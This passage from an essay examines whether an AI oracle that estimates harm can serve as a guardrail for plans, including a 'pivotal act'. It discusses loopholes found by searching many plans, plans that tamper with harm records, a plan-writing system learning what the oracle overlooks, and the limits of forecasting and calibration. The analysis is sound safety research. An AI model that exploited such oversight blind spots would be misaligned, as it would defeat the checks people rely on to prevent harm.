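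This is reasonable for a system that makes forecasts. But an owner who searches many plans for one that reaches a hard goal and passes the guardrail is optimising against the definition, and may find a loophole, such as the plan that kills people only after ten years.

Records of harm can have gaps too. Suppose the oracle learns about harm from death certificates. The theory that harm means people dying and the theory that harm means officials recording deaths fit its data equally well. They make different predictions only about plans that disrupt the records, for example by disabling the computers that hold them. This is a version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

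The 2024 paper gives a partial answer. As long as the records have been accurate, the data can't favour one theory over the other, so a guardrail that drops very few theories will probably keep both. If interfering with the records is also a harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first plan that would do so. It has to block that first plan, because once the records are wrong, new data will count against the true theory.

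### Choosing from many plans

Even if the oracle's estimates are good, an owner who picks a plan because its estimate is low will tend to pick one whose risk the oracle has underestimated. Suppose the owner has 1,000 plans for a very hard goal and rejects any with an estimated risk above 1%. The true risk is 10% for 990 of the plans and 0.1% for the other 10. The oracle makes few mistakes. It puts only one in 100 of the risky plans below the limit, and nine of the 10 safer ones, so about 10 risky plans pass along with nine safer ones.

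About 10 risky plans and 9 safer ones pass. The average risk of a plan that passes is therefore about 5%, although the oracle estimated each one's risk at less than 1%.

Suppose the same oracle judges 1,000 plans for an easier goal, 990 with a 0.1% risk and 10 with a 10% risk. About 891 of the safer plans pass, along with an average of 0.1 risky plans. The average risk of a plan that passes is about 0.1%. Anyone who had tested the oracle only on easy goals would rightly have called its estimates reliable for those goals, but would have been badly wrong to expect the same for the hard one.

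An ideal Bayesian oracle with sensible priors would not have this problem. Because most plans for such a hard goal are risky, it would assign all of them a higher probability of harm. Checking a billion plans would not weaken Proposition 4.3 either, because with probability 1 − δ it holds for every plan at once. But a real oracle would approximate these calculations with a neural network, and the search finds the network's errors.

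The errors might not be random, either. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to make sure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. If developers reward a plan-writing system whenever its plans pass, it will learn what the oracle overlooks. The Scientist AI's safety theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover whatever writes the plans.

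A second oracle would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. In the example with the hard goal, only one risky plan in 10,000 would get past both, and the average risk of a plan that passes would fall from about 5% to about 0.2%. But two oracles that learn from the same data will make many of the same mistakes.

### How well calibrated models are in late 2026

AI forecasts of ordinary events have become very good. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to show that they were better (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points.

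On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is roughly the difference between giving 61% and 50% to what actually happened, and a 0.26-point lead is the difference between 50.1% and 50%. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Larger teams of bots were not always better, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points.

These scores depend on both calibration and knowledge. A forecaster who gives every candidate in a ten-way race a 10% chance may be perfectly calibrated but will score poorly. A good score therefore suggests that a bot is reasonably well calibrated, but doesn't prove that its smallest probabilities are accurate.

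Models are less reliable at recognising when they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. According to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in how many facts it gets right. But when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of declining. If it got 60 out of 100 questions right, it would get about 24 wrong and decline about 16.

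In late October, the firm reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Such large differences between leading models suggest that the rate depends a good deal on training. Developers have some incentive to let models guess, because the overall index from Artificial Analysis (2026) gives correct answers on this test twice as much weight as avoiding wrong ones.

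The test doesn't measure calibration directly, because a model might guess an answer that it rates as probably wrong. An owner could ask it for a probability instead. But an oracle that judges plans has to report its ignorance accurately, and even a model with extensive knowledge may not do so by default.

### From ordinary questions to new plans

The professionals and the bots answered questions about events over the next few months, such as company results and elections. Good Judgment, a forecasting firm with a commercial interest in the matter, argues in *Not So Fast* that AI benchmarks often use questions that sports databases or climate records can answer, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The firm says its clients bring it new situations with very little data. It also argues that nobody has established whether the top systems make their own forecasts or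 mostly combine betting market prices. No market would cover the side effects of a secret plan, so a system could not rely on such prices to predict them.

An owner also needs to know what will happen *if* people follow the plan. Conditional questions like this are harder to answer than questions about whether something will happen. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions, they did significantly worse. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement, and thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

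Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell the owner what the plan would cause. Suppose the owner would release the chip-destroying machines only if a rival were about to build something deadly. Then the probability that many people die, given that the owner releases the machines, is high partly because of the rival. The owner wants to know the risk from the machines themselves. The 2026 paper's "do" notation distinguishes the two, but a system that can represent the causal question may still answer it badly.

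Researchers can rarely check causal forecasts, because they can't rerun the world with one thing changed. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is instead using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This will provide useful evidence about whether AI can tell causes from coincidences, but Freeciv's rules are fixed and known, while a new molecular machine might depend on rules that nobody has discovered.

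Forecasters have also done poorly on AI itself. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. By November, AI had helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Even well-calibrated forecasters will see some 5% events happen, so one miss is weak evidence against them, but errors in the same direction every year are stronger evidence. The case for a pivotal act depends on forecasts of this kind.

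The theory behind the Scientist AI has a similar limit. Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough training, the system will rarely be overconfident on the kinds of questions it usually gets. They accept that it may still be overconfident on some unusual questions, which they compare to experiments in untested conditions that overturn an established scientific theory. A question about whether a plan is harmful is unusual in this way if the plan is unlike anything people have tried.

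Checking how approved plans turn out would not settle the matter either. To be 95% confident that plans the oracle approves do serious harm less than one time in a thousand, people would have to carry out about 3,000 of them without serious harm and wait long enough for slow harms to appear. They could do this with recipes or timetables, and perhaps eventually with new drugs. But they would learn little from the results about a plan to stop every rival AI project, which they could carry out only once.
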